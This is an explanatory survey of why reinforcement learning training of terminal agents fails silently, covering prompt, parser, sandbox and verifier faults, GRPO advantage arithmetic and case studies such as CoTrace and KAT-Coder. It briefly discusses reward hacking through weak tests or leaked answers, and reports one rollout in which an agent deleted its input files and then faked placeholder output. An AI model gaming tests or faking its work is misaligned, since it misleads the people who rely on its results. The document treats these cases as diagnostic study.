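# Why reinforcement learning fails on terminal tasks, and how teams find the cause

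## How reinforcement learning trains a terminal agent, and where faults enter

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts, a program or a person scores the result, and an algorithm changes the model to make the actions that led to high scores more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to train terminal agents, which are language models that work on a computer by typing commands into a shell, the text interface programmers use to compile code, install software and move files. The standard test of these agents is Terminal-Bench, which *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes as 89 hand-written tasks from areas such as system administration, security and data science.

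Reinforcement learning can work well on terminal tasks. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning alone to raise an open 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 20.5% to 29.6%. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) at Tencent raised a 122-billion-parameter model's score from 49.4% to 64.0%. Both teams also describe earlier runs that stalled or collapsed.

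Such failures are hard to trace because much of the training system can be wrong without stopping the run. A silent fault is a defect that changes what the training program receives, learns or logs without raising an error or warning (Gou and Lu, 2026, *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*). One of their examples comes from version 1.3 of Gymnasium, a library of training environments. In one mode, its statistics left out the first reward of every episode except an environment's first, and training continued. Terminal training has many more places where silent faults can occur, and a single task passes through most of them within one training step.

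### One task on its way to a score

In the Terminal-Bench task financial-document-processor, the agent has to classify a set of documents and write the amounts from the invoices among them to a file called summary.csv. Like every task in the benchmark, it has four parts: an instruction in plain language, a container with the necessary files and programs, a suite of tests, and a reference solution. Teams reserve Terminal-Bench for testing and train on thousands of similar tasks, but the mechanics are the same.

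Faults can enter as early as the instruction. For example, the tests may require a column name that isn't in the instruction. Yang and colleagues call this a hidden requirement, and agreement between instruction and tests carried the largest weight in the audit that selected their training tasks. With a batch of such tasks, the reward curve, which plots average reward against training steps, climbs and then levels off at a height that is easy to mistake for the model's limit.

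Next, the training system starts several sandboxes, the isolated containers or machines in which the agent's commands will run, because the training method needs several attempts at the same task. Each complete attempt, with every command and output, is a rollout. Ivison and colleagues use 32 rollouts of each of 8 tasks, so each update needs at least 256. Some containers start in a state that no agent could work in. When the team tried another group's dataset, it had to throw out 509 of 5,648 container images because a small utility in them did not support an option that the team's software relied on. If those images had stayed in, about 9% of the tasks would presumably have scored zero whatever the model did, and the curve would have been slightly lower throughout, with no sign of the cause.

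The harness is the program that connects the model to the sandbox. It builds the prompt from the instruction, a description of how to issue commands, and the history so far. The model then chooses its next action. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. An omission in the prompt affects every rollout. For example, if the prompt doesn't explain how to hand in finished work, reward can stay at zero from the first training step, and the reward curve looks the same as it would if the tasks were too hard.

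The policy answers with text, such as a command that lists the documents, and the harness has to find the command in that text. How hard the format is to follow matters a good deal. Terminus-2, the harness released with Terminal-Bench, expects raw keystrokes, which small models struggle to produce. Before any reinforcement learning, the same 9-billion-parameter model scored 37.9% with Terminus-2 and 49.4% with the simpler harness of Ivison and colleagues on Terminal-Bench Lite, a companion set of 100 tasks. In a training run, a format problem like this would give a reward that starts low and rises slowly, while the policy learns the format before it learns to sort invoices.

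The sandbox runs the command and the harness returns the output, or an error if the command exceeds its time limit (120 seconds in the setup of Ivison and colleagues). If the agent tries to install a program that reads scanned pages, for example, the installation may finish on a fast machine but time out on a crowded one, so the same decision leads to success in one rollout and failure in another. Ivison and colleagues saw something similar when they compared a commercial sandbox service with their own cluster. Installations often ran faster on the service, and fewer runs timed out. This noise makes reward rise more slowly or drift with the load on the machines.

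Then the cycle repeats, for up to 64 commands in one team's runs and more than 300 in the other's. A history that long can exceed the text the model can take in at once, so the harness has to shorten it. In one campaign by Yang and colleagues, 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed because of a mismatch between two length settings. The agents kept only a short fragment of their history and repeated finished work. Their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more of them ran out of time. The run still produced rollouts and rewards, so a fault like this would look like slow learning on a reward curve.

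A rollout normally ends when the agent submits its work or hits a limit, but some are cancelled first. To avoid waiting for slow rollouts, Yang and colleagues launched about 560 per step, kept the first 512 to finish and cancelled the rest. The hardest families of tasks were over-represented among the cancelled rollouts, but the counter of completed rollouts still showed a full batch. Because the average reward excludes the cancelled rollouts, the reward curve can overstate how well the policy does on long tasks.

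Finally the verifier, here the test suite, inspects the sandbox and assigns a reward of 1 if summary.csv passes and 0 if it does not. Weak tests, or an answer that someone left in the container, let the policy collect reward without doing the task (reward hacking). Reward then rises while scores on held-out tasks, which the policy never trains on, stay flat. A verifier that crashes or times out can give a correct solution a zero. If this happens often enough, reward falls even though the policy has not become worse. As a precaution, the pipeline in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which is about agents that operate desktop and web programs, records environment and verifier errors separately from task outcomes and keeps genuine failures in the training data.

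### From eight scores to one update

Eight rollouts have now finished, say, and two of them have passed. The trainer, the program that changes the model's weights, has to turn these eight numbers into an update. A widely used recipe is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older method PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second model, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the critic and compares each rollout with the others on the same task. For rollout *i* in a group of *G*, with reward *r*, the group-relative advantage is

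$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

With two rewards of 1 and six of 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, and the rarer a success is, the larger its advantage. Some teams leave out the division, including Ivison and colleagues, who only subtract the mean. That would give +0.75 and −0.25 here.

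Every token (a word or piece of a word) that the policy produces in a rollout receives the advantage of the whole rollout. If a successful agent first ran ten commands in a useless search, the update makes that search more likely too.

The trainer then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. It weights each token by the importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it, and clips that ratio so that one batch cannot move the policy too far. This assumes that both probabilities are computed the same way. In practice, one piece of software generates the rollouts and another computes the update. If the two give different probabilities for the same token under the same weights (training-inference mismatch), a run that had been improving can break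 down.

If all eight rollouts fail, each reward equals the mean, so every numerator and the standard deviation are zero. The formula is then undefined, as *Know What You Know* (2026) points out, and implementations set the advantage to zero. Eight successes give the same result. Such a zero-variance group still uses sandbox time but contributes nothing to the update. *TRCA* (2026) notes that the eight agents may still have behaved differently. For example, one may have sorted every document and made a mistake in the last column, while another may never have opened a file. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which studies agents that repair code repositories, cites this as a reason to grade rollouts with the same test result by how well they debugged.

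These groups are common. According to *RLVP* (2026), groups that all fail predominate early in training on long tasks, and groups that all succeed predominate once the policy has nearly mastered them, so the method gets no signal at either end. *DAPO* (2025) introduced the partial remedy of discarding such groups and sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. Ivison and colleagues also do this. Roughly 40% of the tasks they sampled produced only zeros, and on an easier dataset, where all-success groups accumulated, each step late in training needed seven times the minimum number of rollouts. Filtering also affects monitoring, because the mean of a mixed group is always between 0 and 1. A team that plots only the groups it kept will therefore see a respectable average even when the policy fails most tasks outright.

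When Yang and colleagues tried GRPO on their own tasks, reward fluctuated without a trend, and the model solved 46 of the 89 test tasks at both step 10 and step 20. Two checkpoints are weak evidence, but the team partly blamed groups with no variance in reward. For its main run, it chose PPO with a critic, which needs only one rollout per task.

False scores do the most damage in groups that should have contributed nothing to training. If all eight rollouts fail but the verifier passes one by mistake, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest that eight pass-or-fail rewards can produce, and the group's entire effect on training comes from the mistake. If all eight solutions are correct but a crashed test gives one a zero, that solution gets an advantage of −2.65. False scores also do damage in mixed groups. If the verifier times out on one of the two successes in the worked example,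 that rollout's advantage drops from +1.73 to −0.38, and the trainer makes the commands that solved the task less likely.

Teams can quarantine a rollout, which means removing it from training, when the infrastructure caused its failure. But this also changes the advantages of the remaining rollouts. If three of the six failures are removed, the two successes are in a group of five, and each has an advantage of +1.22. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* therefore describes a check that groups are complete, so that missing rollouts cannot alter the comparison unnoticed.

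### What the terminal adds

Supervised training, in which a model imitates a fixed set of worked examples, is easier to debug because the examples exist before training starts, anyone can read them, and a faulty model does not alter them. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own training data. This can improve results. *DeepSeekMath* reports that, on mathematics problems, training on fresh samples from the current model clearly beat training on samples from the initial model, though only later in the run. But faults also feed back into the data. If false zeros teach the policy to avoid installing software, later rollouts will contain few installations, and the logs will contain less and less evidence of the original fault.

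A terminal agent also runs whatever code it writes. It can fill the disk, kill its own shell or start a process that never ends, and the harness may then report the same timeout as it would for a broken machine. The policy should learn from crashes it caused, but not from an overloaded server. Repeating the command does not always show which one was responsible. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) treats the sandbox as random in its formal model of the agent, even though ordinary deterministic code implements it, because network responses and random seeds can vary between runs.

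The changes a command makes persist for the rest of the rollout. When Ivison and colleagues tested their trained model on financial-document-processor, the agent accidentally deleted the original documents in one rollout. It then created placeholder files under the same names, wrote the invoice figures into the CSV by hand, and scored zero. Someone who reads only the end of that rollout would see the agent faking its work but miss the deletion that led to it.

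Small error rates also compound over long episodes. If one command in a thousand fails for reasons outside the policy's control, and the failures are independent, a rollout of 10 commands has a 1% chance of at least one such failure. The chance is 26% for a rollout of 300 commands and 91% for a group of eight such rollouts. A sandbox service that looks reliable per command can therefore affect nearly every comparison the trainer makes.

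The trainer usually gets one number per rollout. *Branching Policy Optimization* formally describes a reward that is typically zero at every step before the last, where it is either 0 or 1. Yang and colleagues say a single batch takes hundreds of sandbox-hours. They switched to a finer score, the number of individual checks passed divided by 20, which helped distinguish a half-finished task from an untouched one. This score still arrives at the end of the rollout and doesn't show which of several hundred turns went wrong.

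### Many causes, few symptoms

The reward curve summarizes the whole process in one line, so it can go wrong in only a few ways. It can stay flat or rise too slowly. It can collapse, meaning that reward, or the variety of the policy's output, drops sharply in a run that had been improving. It can also rise while held-out scores do not. Each of these failures can come from the learning problem itself or from the surrounding software, and the curve looks much the same in either case.

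| Symptom | Possible cause in the tasks or the algorithm | Possible cause in the surrounding software |
|---|---|---|
| Flat reward | Tasks beyond the policy's reach, so that every group fails | Prompt without submission instructions; containers that do not work |
| Slow rise | Few mixed groups per batch; learning rate too low | Awkward command format; lost history; timeouts under load |
| Collapse | Updates that move the policy too far | Training-inference mismatch; a growing share of sandbox errors scored as failures |
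| Reward rises, held-out scores do not | Overfitting to the training tasks | Weak tests or leaked answers; cancelled slow rollouts |

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs on one or a few graphics processors, suggests what to check first for several dashboard signals. If the reward is stuck at zero, Verma checks the spread of rewards within groups and the code that extracts the answer. If the reward rises while evaluation scores fall, Verma examines each component of the reward separately and audits what the agent does. If the reward is above zero but the share of solved tasks stays flat, Verma checks whether the model can reach a solution at all. The book also uses entropy, which measures how varied the policy's choices are and is not part of the reward curve. If entropy collapses and then explodes, Verma looks at it alongside the spread of rewards and the length of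 the outputs.

Additional signals can also be ambiguous. Yang and colleagues warn that a rising number of turns may reflect useful extra work, repetition that happens to earn reward, or the loss of history described above. A length penalty will address the repetition but won't fix the loss of history.

Other faults have no visible symptom. Gou and Lu deliberately corrupted the data passing between the trainer and simulated control tasks, such as a swinging pendulum. When they altered at most 10% of the values, a threshold on the learning curve caught no more than one faulty run in ten. A healthy-looking curve was therefore weak evidence in these experiments that the data were right. That detection rate may not apply to terminal tasks, most of which give less frequent rewards.

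## CoTrace: reward stuck at zero because the agent was never told how to submit

In *CoTrace* (2026), a missing submission instruction kept reward at zero and at first looked like a limit of the model's ability.

To improve a terminal agent, the team alternates between searching for a better harness while the model stays fixed and training the model under the adopted harness. One version of the training step uses reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, and takes its software and core algorithm from the TMAX project of Ivison and colleagues. An appendix records what went wrong at first.

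### No submissions in any run

The agent had to end each rollout with a submission action but never produced one, so every rollout scored zero and every group-relative advantage was zero too.

The team tested whether rollouts were too short. The response budget limits how many tokens the policy can produce, and 88% of rollouts were hitting a limit before they finished. A larger budget reduced that share to 0%, but the agent still never submitted.

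The fault was in the code that builds the prompt. The environment produced a description of each task for the agent, but the training software discarded it on reset. The user message should have presented the task in a template, but it contained only raw text from the task catalogue. The original system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) mentioned how to submit, but an override replaced it. The sandbox also opened in a different working directory from the one where the task images put their files.

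Reward rose above zero after the team restored the template and corrected the directory. The appendix reports these repairs together, so it isn't clear whether either would have been enough alone. It also omits the model's name, the number of runs and the reward after the repairs. The account of the missing text is slightly inconsistent. The paper attributes the zeros to a missing system prompt, but that prompt, printed elsewhere in the paper, covers only the format of an action (some reasoning, then exactly one shell command) and contains no submission instruction. That instruction was presumably in the task template.

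The repaired system could learn. In the main experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model and its harness improved from solving 78 of 102 tasks to solving 90, and the team attributes seven of the twelve extra tasks to reinforcement learning.

### Why it looked like a weak model

Small models often score close to zero on terminal tasks. In *Endless Terminals* (2026), three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters solved between 0.0% and 2.2% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 before reinforcement learning. In *CoTrace*, a 2-billion-parameter model solved only 10 of the 102 tasks. So a team that sees only zeros on its first day can reasonably suspect the model.

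But the same paper contains strong evidence against this explanation. With the standard harness and no training, the 9-billion-parameter model solved 77 or 78 of 102 tasks from the same collection as the training tasks. The agent also has to finish differently in the two setups. The standard prompt tells it to stop calling tools and briefly confirm what it did, but the training software rejects any reply without a command. It would therefore have rejected the last message of an agent that finished the standard way, which may be why the policy never found the submission action by chance.

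Truncation was a reasonable suspect because a rollout that runs out of tokens can't submit. It did cause zero rewards in *SWE-Master* (2026), which trains agents to repair code repositories. Truncated rollouts received zero despite partial progress, average reward declined, and training eventually collapsed. *SWE-Master* fixed this by making every rollout end in a submission.

In *CoTrace*, the truncation probably resulted from the missing submission instructions, since an agent that doesn't know how to finish may keep working until its budget runs out. The larger budget removed the truncation, but the agent still never submitted, so truncation could not have been the whole explanation. Automatic submission might have hidden the fault, because some rollouts would probably have passed and raised the reward above zero while the prompt was still wrong.

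### How many zeros are too many?

A simple calculation shows when a run of failures is too long to be bad luck. If each rollout succeeds with probability *p*, and the rollouts are independent, the probability that all *N* fail is

$$P(\text{all fail}) = (1-p)^N$$

For a success rate of 5% and 256 rollouts, the probability that every rollout fails is 0.95²⁵⁶, or about 2 in a million. The table gives this probability for other success rates and for three amounts of training data.

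| True success rate | 32 rollouts (one CoTrace step) | 256 rollouts (one TMAX step) | 2,304 rollouts (one CoTrace training stage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 0.0002% | practically zero |
| 1% | 72% | 7.6% | about 1 in 11 billion |
| 0.1% | 97% | 77% | 10% |

One small batch of zero rewards therefore means little. But a team can combine batches from successive steps, because the policy stays essentially unchanged while every advantage is zero.

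The independence assumption is a serious weakness because rollouts on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the policy always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, so its average success rate is still 5%. If the 256 rollouts are 32 attempts at each of 8 randomly chosen tasks, they all fail whenever none of the 8 tasks is solvable, which has a probability of 0.95⁸, or 66%. Under independence, the probability would be 2 in a million. With 8 attempts at each of 32 tasks, it is 19%, so a run of zeros is much more informative when the rollouts are spread over more tasks.

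The calculation can show that the success rate is very low but not why, since an impossible task and a missing instruction both give zero. To tell them apart, a team needs an estimate of what the rate should be, such as one from the same model in another harness. The 9-billion-parameter model failed about 24 of 102 tasks under the standard harness. If four training tasks were drawn at random from a similar set, the chance that the model would fail all four is only about 0.3%, so a single training step with no successes would already be suspicious. The comparison is loose because the team deliberately included some unsolved tasks in training and sampled the model's answers differently.

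Difficult tasks usually produce a few successes when the software works. *SkyRL-Agent* (2025), which also concerns repository repair, reports very high failure rates, such as 50 out of 64, for agents with only a shell. The team found training slow and inefficient, but the agents still had some successes to learn from.

### Checks that need no statistics

The quickest check is to read the exact prompt that reaches the model, after every template, reset and override has been applied. Reading the configuration files is not enough, because they can contain a correct template that never reaches the model. In the failed runs, the prompt contained only a task description and did not explain how to finish.

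A second check is to count submissions separately from rewards. If 256 rollouts produce 200 submissions and no successes, the tasks may be too hard or the tests may be wrong. If there are no submissions, the score doesn't measure the quality of the work. Logging why each rollout ended also helps. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) separates invalid attempts, such as those with a malformed tool call, from valid attempts that failed, and gives them different rewards.

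Automatic labels can still attribute a failure to the wrong component. *CoTrace* uses rules to label the cause of each failure in its harness search, but its two rules for rollouts that fail without an error would not have identified a missing submission instruction. If the rollout stops early, the failure is attributed to the model with a confidence of 0.60. If it uses up its steps, the cause is labeled ambiguous.

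The third check is to submit a known solution by hand, in the same sandbox and through the same harness as the training runs. It should score 1. If it scores 0, the problem is in the submission mechanism, the working directory or the verifier. This check doesn't replace reading the prompt, because a person who already knows the submission command can pass even if the prompt omits it.

Verl-SWE-RL's *Rewards & Throughput*, part of a set of operating notes for training coding agents, describes another case in which every reward was 0.0, although the grader ran and the agents' own tests appeared to pass. Testing a known solution would have been the most useful check. The system used Harbor, a framework that runs the agent, its sandbox and the verifier (Ruan, Griggs and colleagues, 2025). Each Harbor task includes a test script that writes the reward.

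The tasks needed to download a repository that contained part of the grading code. On this system the download ran inside the sandbox, which had no access to GitHub. The download failed, but Harbor only logged a warning. The grader then couldn't import the missing code, the test script exited with an error, and the reward file received a 0. Reading the prompt or counting submissions would not have exposed the fault, because the agents could finish normally. The developers fixed it by storing a copy of the repository and making it available in every sandbox. They then checked that the copy was there and that the test output contained results instead of an error. The notes describe how the fault works, but they name no author and give no figures for the affected runs, so they don't show how common it is.

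### Commands that never run

An agent can also look incapable because its commands never reach the shell. *CoTrace* gives the following examples from a pilot that used a different family of models and had an AI system propose changes to the harness.

| Observed failure | Change to the harness | Solved tasks before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote shell commands as ordinary text, so nothing executed them | Recover commands from the text | 0 → 2 |
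| The model server rejected the format of tool calls, and every task ended at step 0 | Bypass that format | 0 → 3 |
| The model didn't create files that the verifier required | Check for required output | 3 → 2 |
| The model assumed that unavailable commands existed | Check the environment first | 2 → 4 |

The team considers all four diagnoses correct, but the third change didn't help. The counts are small, and scores on the main 102-task set varied by about two tasks between evaluations, so the size of each gain is uncertain. The first two rows are still informative, because no task can succeed if no command runs.

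Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, isolated this kind of fault in reinforcement learning. Their models solved programming problems and could call a tool to test their Python code, a setting similar to a terminal but not the same. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model twice, for 150 steps each time, and changed only the parser, the code that finds tool calls in the model's text. With the wrong parser, the model produced 8,689 outputs that looked like tool calls, but the system executed only 10, so to the training system the model seemed to have rarely tried to use the tool. With the right parser, the system executed 16,844 calls.

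However, correcting the parser did not improve the model's results. Both versions solved 430 of 542 held-out problems before training. After training, the version with the wrong parser still solved 430, and the version with the corrected parser solved 427. The experiment used one random seed, but it gives no reason to assume that repairing the interface will raise scores by itself.

A related test by Wang and Sang shows why such faults can survive a careful search. The template that tells the model how to write a tool call has to match the parser that reads it. In 200 test cases, the system recognised no calls with the original pair, and still none when the researchers replaced only the template or only the parser. When they replaced both, it recognised 196. An engineer who tries one change at a time and reverts it when nothing improves would reject both of the necessary changes. To detect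 this kind of fault, the researchers forced the model to make a tool call and checked that the server could read it. A successful forced call doesn't guarantee that ordinary calls will work, but if it fails, we can infer little about the model from a count of zero.

Small details in a prompt can have the same effect. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a tool-use evaluation whose prompt included an example dialogue with the speaker label "you:". Models copied the label into their replies, the parser rejected them, and the team lost a full run. A parser mismatch can also stop training immediately. In Verl-SWE-RL's *Training Startup*, a model wrote its tool calls in XML while the parser expected JSON. The system found no tool calls in a batch of as many as 1,024 attempts and crashed at the first step, which made the fault obvious.

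Even when some rollouts succeed, missing submissions can distort a comparison between models. *CoTrace* tested three versions of its 9-billion-parameter model on 300 repository-repair problems, using a harness from another project. The version trained on worked examples solved 24.7%, compared with 34.7% for the original model, but it failed to produce a patch for 155 problems, compared with 108 for the original. Among the problems that did reach the verifier, the gap was smaller: the trained version solved 51.0% and the original solved 54.2%. With the harness developed alongside it, the trained version solved 35.0% with no change to its weights.

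### When the task really is too hard

If a known solution passes, the prompt is complete and the agent submits its work, the model may really be unable to do the task. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied this situation in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, using a graph-search problem that their starting model never solved. They tried methods that provide more frequent rewards, encourage varied attempts or assign credit more precisely, but none worked. When they added easier problems to the training data without changing the algorithm, the model eventually learned to solve the original ones.

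Easy tasks are also useful for testing the software. A team can ask the agent to create one file with a given name and contents, which almost any model that can use a shell should manage. In the failed CoTrace runs, this task would also have scored zero, because the agent would have created the file but not known how to submit it.

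## KAT-Coder: sandbox errors mistaken for an algorithm problem

A missing instruction affects every rollout, so one attempt at an easy task can expose it. A fault that affects only one rollout in six is easier to miss, because a single attempt will probably succeed and training still makes some progress. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the KwaiKAT team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou worked on its learning algorithm for some time before finding faults of this kind in its sandboxes. Most of the account concerns agents that repair code repositories. This is close to terminal work, since the agents run commands and edit files in a sandbox and tests score the result.

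### Tuning first, auditing later

In early training of the previous model, KAT-Coder-V2, runs often crashed. More commonly, the reward rose slowly and took much longer to level off. The team blamed the reinforcement learning algorithm. It put considerable effort into tuning hyperparameters (settings chosen before a run, such as the learning rate) and tried new variants of the algorithm, but tuning alone did not fix the reward curve.

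The mistake is understandable because a low learning rate also makes reward rise slowly. The sandbox failures were also infrequent and hard to reproduce, so an engineer who repeated a suspicious rollout would often have seen it work. The team found the cause only when it trained on more samples and supervised its runs more closely. It then audited a sample of early rollouts and attributed at least one failure in roughly 16% of them to the sandbox rather than the policy.

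That rate is high for a method that compares rollouts with each other. If the failures are independent, 75% of groups of eight contain at least one affected rollout.

### How the faults reached the reward

The first fault started with a shortage of disk space on the machines that hosted the sandboxes. Each task has its own container image, which holds the repository and the software it depends on. Training needed many of these large images at once, and at peak times they filled about 95% of the disk space. The machines then ran garbage collection, the automatic deletion of unused data, almost continuously. This slowed the sandboxes, and some took so long to start or run a command that they timed out. These timeouts made 6–7% of all rollouts invalid.

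The team changed the image manager to delete an image early if the next training steps are unlikely to use it. Disk use fell to about 60%, invalid rollouts fell below 1%, and sandboxes started faster. A longer time limit might also have reduced the timeouts, but the disks would have stayed full. The team doesn't say whether the trainer had scored the invalid rollouts as zero or dropped them. Scoring them as zero would have given the policy a wrong training signal, while dropping them would mainly have wasted computing time.

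The second fault involved environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they run, such as the list of directories to search for software. When the team's framework started a remote sandbox, it set some variables that overrode the system's own configuration, so some verifiers read the wrong values and returned wrong results. The team doesn't name the variables, but if one of them told Python where to find its libraries, for example, the tests could load the wrong version of a library and reject a correct repair.

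This fault corrupted the verdicts on 6–7% of samples, and fixing it brought the rate below 1%. It is harder to notice than a timeout because the rollout finishes normally and receives a score. Many safeguards would miss it. For example, the training system in *ClawGym II* (2026) discards rollouts with explicit sandbox failures, such as a connection error or a failed start, but it would keep a rollout that finished normally with the wrong verdict.

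A third fault was the most severe for a single rollout. One "sandbox boundary misalignment" could leave the agent with empty observations for about 40 steps. The team doesn't explain the term, but the harness and the sandbox may have placed the boundary between one command's output and the next at different points. The agent would then have kept issuing commands without seeing their results. If the agent failed for that reason, training would have discouraged even its sensible choices.

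*Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes a better-documented boundary error in the sandbox service that Amazon uses for agent training. After each command, a small program in the sandbox sends a message with the exit status, a number that shows whether the command succeeded. If the message arrived in two pieces, an earlier version of the software could report a failed command as successful. In a test designed to trigger the error, that version reported all 200 failing commands as successful. It had also run in production training, but the team's records don't show how often the error occurred there.

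Unreliable commands do not always harm training. The KwaiKAT team includes missing dependencies, temporary command failures and truncated output in some of its training data so that the model learns to keep investigating. An agent can learn to recover from a failed command if the verifier still judges the final result correctly, but it has no chance to respond to a wrong verdict because the verdict comes after its last action.

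### How a 6.5% error rate can swamp the successes

If a policy solves a difficult task 2% of the time, 10,000 rollouts will include about 200 successes and 9,800 failures. Suppose the verifier gets 6.5% of its verdicts wrong, the middle of the KwaiKAT team's range, at the same rate for successes and failures. It would then reward 187 of the successes and 637 of the failures, so 77% of the 824 rewarded rollouts would be failures.

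For a success rate *p* and an error rate *ε*, the share of failures among rewarded rollouts is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\varepsilon}{(1-p)\,\varepsilon + p\,(1-\varepsilon)}$$

This share is more than half whenever *ε* is larger than *p*, so the same error rate does far more damage on tasks the policy rarely solves.

Even so, random errors do not reverse the direction of learning on average. A real success receives an average reward of 0.935 and a failure receives 0.065, so the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.87 but keeps its sign. The mistaken rewards fall on all sorts of failures, and over many updates their effects largely cancel out. In the meantime they add noise. For a method that subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, and if successes and failures affect the weights about equally strongly, the number of rollouts needed for an equally precise update grows by roughly

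$$\frac{q(1-q)}{p(1-p)(1-2\varepsilon)^2}, \qquad q = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon$$

Here *q* is the share of rollouts that receive a reward. The fraction compares the variance of the recorded rewards with that of the correct ones, and the squared term accounts for the smaller difference between success and failure.

| True success rate | Failures among rewarded rollouts (6.5% errors) | Rollouts needed (6.5% errors) | Failures among rewarded rollouts (1% errors) | Rollouts needed (1% errors) |
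|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 77% | 5.1 times as many | 33% | 1.5 times as many |
| 10% | 38% | 1.9 times as many | 8% | 1.1 times as many |
| 50% | 6.5% | 1.3 times as many | 1% | 1.04 times as many |

A fivefold increase on the hardest tasks would fit the slow reward curves the team saw. It explains the crashes less well, because noise unrelated to the agent's behaviour doesn't push the policy consistently in any wrong direction.

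The errors can also make training look healthier on a dashboard. With correct verdicts, 15% of groups of eight on the 2% task contain a success, and the rest have zero reward variance. With 6.5% of verdicts reversed, about 50% of groups contain both rewards and zeros. In about 70% of these mixed groups, no agent solved the task.

This analysis assumes that errors are symmetric. The team describes the fault as flipping rewards but doesn't say how many errors went in each direction. If the verifier's only error is marking successes as failures, the same 10,000 rollouts produce 187 rewards, all for genuine successes. The trainer would then need about 7% more rollouts instead of five times as many, and the share of mixed groups would fall only from 15% to 14%, so the fault would be hard to notice.

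Some evidence suggests that lost successes are the more common error. Yan and colleagues ran reference solutions, which should always pass, under different settings for network access, memory, processors and time zone. In one collection of repository-repair tasks, the verdict depended on these settings for 115 of 2,401 tasks (4.8%). In another, it depended on them for 15 of 500 tasks, 11 of them because of a blocked network connection. This test could find only lost successes. But when they looked for false successes, they found only two tasks in the smaller collection whose official tests accepted an empty solution. In one large training campaign, false successes on these two tasks made up less than 0.4% of all scores.

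Some teams deliberately give zero reward when the sandbox fails, even though the program may be correct. *Code-A1* (2026), which trains one model to write programs and another to write tests, does this if the sandbox still doesn't respond after up to five attempts. The paper's reason is that all the samples in a group then get the same reward and so have no effect on training. That is true when the fault affects the whole group, but if it affects only one of several correct programs, the trainer penalises that program.

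The effect of errors also depends on whether they occur at random or on the same tasks every time. A wrong environment variable probably affects the same verifiers repeatedly. A verifier that rejects every solution, or accepts every solution, gives the group zero reward variance. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in about 2.5% of the tasks inspected, the verifier itself applied the reference solution before testing. Such consistent errors waste rollouts but distort training less than errors that affect only some rollouts in a group.

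### Did the repairs stop the collapses?

After the repairs, the overall rate of sandbox errors fell from roughly 16% to below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often. The evidence for the individual repairs is fairly good, since timeouts fell along with disk use. The evidence that the repairs reduced the collapses is weaker. These results come from the developer, who doesn't report the number of runs or collapses, the size of the audit, or the criteria for attributing failures to the sandbox.

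For KAT-Coder-V2.5, the team also trained with a wider range of harnesses, used PPO with a critic that receives the rollout's outcome as input, and added rewards for partial progress. It also removed a token mismatch that had affected about 40% of samples in tasks of around 200 turns. Any of these changes could have made training more stable, and the team reports no run in which it repaired only the sandbox.

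The audit's 16% figure counts every rollout with at least one sandbox failure, and some of those rollouts may still have received the right score. The timeouts and wrong verdicts add up to 12–14%, which fits the total if few rollouts had both. In some cases it is also unclear whether the sandbox or the agent was at fault, because an agent can break its own sandbox. DeepSeek, which ran millions of sandboxes at once to train the model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), often saw agents crash the environment unintentionally.

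Yan and colleagues came closer to a controlled test of whether better infrastructure improves the trained model. They ran six pairs of training runs for 150 steps each and chose their analysis in advance. One run in each pair used the original grading system. The other used a package that removed tasks with defective tests, reused sandboxes after checking them, and restricted access to them. The models trained with the package solved 46.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 48.4% for the models trained without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −4.2 to −0.4 percentage points, although a second test suited to so few pairs gave a p-value of 0.06.

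The experiment doesn't show that cleaner grading is harmful, because the package also changed the training tasks, and about half of all gradings had to wait for a new sandbox. Both versions already retried infrastructure failures that the trainer detected, so there were probably fewer errors left to remove than in the early KAT-Coder runs. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that every improvement in reliability will raise scores.

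### How common are sandbox faults elsewhere?

Other laboratories report similar faults at rates from well below 1% to about 30%, but they count different things. Du and colleagues, at Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, quarantined rollouts that ended in a timeout or a failed set-up. When they trained the same model with three harnesses on the same sandbox software, they quarantined 2.4%, 6.4% and 7.1% of rollouts, so the failure rate doesn't depend on the sandbox alone.

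At Amazon, the rate varied even more between training campaigns. In three of them, an estimated 0.3%, 3.0% and 8.8% of attempts failed because of the sandbox. Almost all the failures in the worst of the three occurred when the cluster's admission services, which have to approve each new container, were unreachable. In a fourth campaign, 30.5% of attempts to start a sandbox failed overall, but only 0.3% failed in 27 of the 39 runs. The failures were concentrated in the other 12 runs, where repeated attempts also inflated the count.

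| Source | What the team counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* | Rollouts with any sandbox failure, before the repairs | about 16% |
| Du and colleagues | Rollouts quarantined after a timeout or failed set-up | 2.4–7.1% |
| Yan and colleagues, first three campaigns | Attempts that failed because of the sandbox | 0.3–8.8% |
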